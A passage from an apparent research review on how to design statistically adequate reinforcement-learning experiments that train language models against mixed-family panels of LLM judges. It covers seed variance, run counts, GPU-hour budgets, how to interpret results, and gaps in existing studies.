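Measured seed deviations vary widely. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports about 0.5 points for GRPO on the average of six mathematics benchmarks. *MLToolBench* (2026) found 1.0 for a 35-billion-parameter agent trained on machine-learning tasks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found about 4.4 when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe it tested. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL,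 uses a measured value of about 5.

| Seed deviation | Seeds per arm for a 2.5-point effect | Seeds per arm for a 0.6-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 100 |
| 4.4 | 50 | 861 |
| 5.0 | 64 | 1,112 |

The smallest numbers of runs are too small to use in practice, because researchers need several runs to estimate the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1.0 estimated from three seeds has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 6.3.

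More test prompts cannot replace more training seeds because, as *What Broke & Why* points out, variation between prompts does not show how much results vary between training runs.

Pairing runs by seed and comparing the two arms within each pair can reduce the number of runs needed. If the two arms' scores have a correlation of $c$ across seeds, the experiment needs $16(1-c)(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in three paired runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and these differences varied much less than either method's scores did. Pairing might help less in a panel experiment, because different judges may push policies in less similar directions.

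Three pairs are too few to give a significant result in an exact test that makes no assumption about the distribution. Even if all three favour the panel, as in Afrin and Shihab's pilot on disputed examples, the two-sided p-value is 0.25. If there are six pairs and all favour the panel, it is 0.03.

The full experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose the same-family panel has three Qwen judges and the cross-family panel has one of them plus a Llama and a Gemma judge. The experiment would then have five single-judge arms, one repeated-sampling arm and two panels. With four rotations and two policy families, there would be at most 64 cells, or 384 runs at six seeds each. RaRE training took about 8 GPU-hours, so 384 runs of that length would take about 3,100 GPU-hours. Testing durability would take several times more, because RaRE trained for only 100 steps. With 100 seeds per cell, even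 the short runs would take about 51,000 GPU-hours.

### Which results would count?

Before they start, researchers should name the main comparison and the smallest difference they consider worthwhile. Comparing the cross-family and same-family panels is the most direct test of mixing families.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The cross-family panel beats every control on anchors and held-out judges, and its policy declines later or less at equal KL divergence | mixing families makes improvements more robust |
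| Both panels beat the single-judge arms by the same amount | several models help, but mixing families adds nothing |
| The cross-family panel only matches repeated sampling | the gain comes from less noise or finer scores |
| The panel beats its average member but not the best judge chosen in advance, or its lead disappears when accuracy is matched | the gain comes from a stronger judge |
| Held-out judges prefer the cross-family policy, but answer keys and human raters do not | LLM judges share a taste across families |
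| The cross-family policy leads early but later collapses like the others | the panel improves early training but not durability |

A difference that is not statistically significant would count against mixed families only if the confidence interval also excluded any worthwhile benefit. If the smallest worthwhile benefit is one point, an interval from −0.4 to +0.6 would be evidence against a useful effect, while an interval from −2 to +4 would be inconclusive.

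The result may differ between policy families or tasks, and an average could hide the difference. If the panel helps Qwen policies by three points and harms Llama policies by two, the average is a gain of half a point, which is far from the result for either family.

### Which parts have researchers already tested?

The three experiments that trained language models against mixed panels of LLM judges cover only part of this design.

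| Part of the design | Coverage so far |
|---|---|
| Every panel member alone | Liu and colleagues; only some members in the two mathematics experiments |
| Best single judge, chosen in advance | none |
| Repeated sampling at equal cost | none alongside a panel |
| Same-family panel | none |
| Cross-family panel | all three, but without matched accuracy |
| Held-out judge from an unused family | Liu and colleagues, with one judge and no rotation |
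| Several policy families under a panel | none |
| Exact anchor | all three |
| Blind human ratings | none |
| Error covariance throughout training | none |
| Training well past the peak | *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* |
| Comparison at equal KL divergence | none |

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel for evaluation, and the debate experiments used repeated verdicts, but neither study trained a policy against a mixed panel, so neither fills these gaps.

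The useful addition that needs the least compute would be to add a same-family panel and a repeated-sampling arm to RaRE's experiments. Running those two arms and a cross-family panel with six seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours at RaRE's training length. The cross-family arm would have to be new, because by the time Liu and colleagues ran their later experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer returned the token probabilities that RaRE needs. Open-weight judges that researchers run themselves would avoid this problem and make the experiment easier to repeat.
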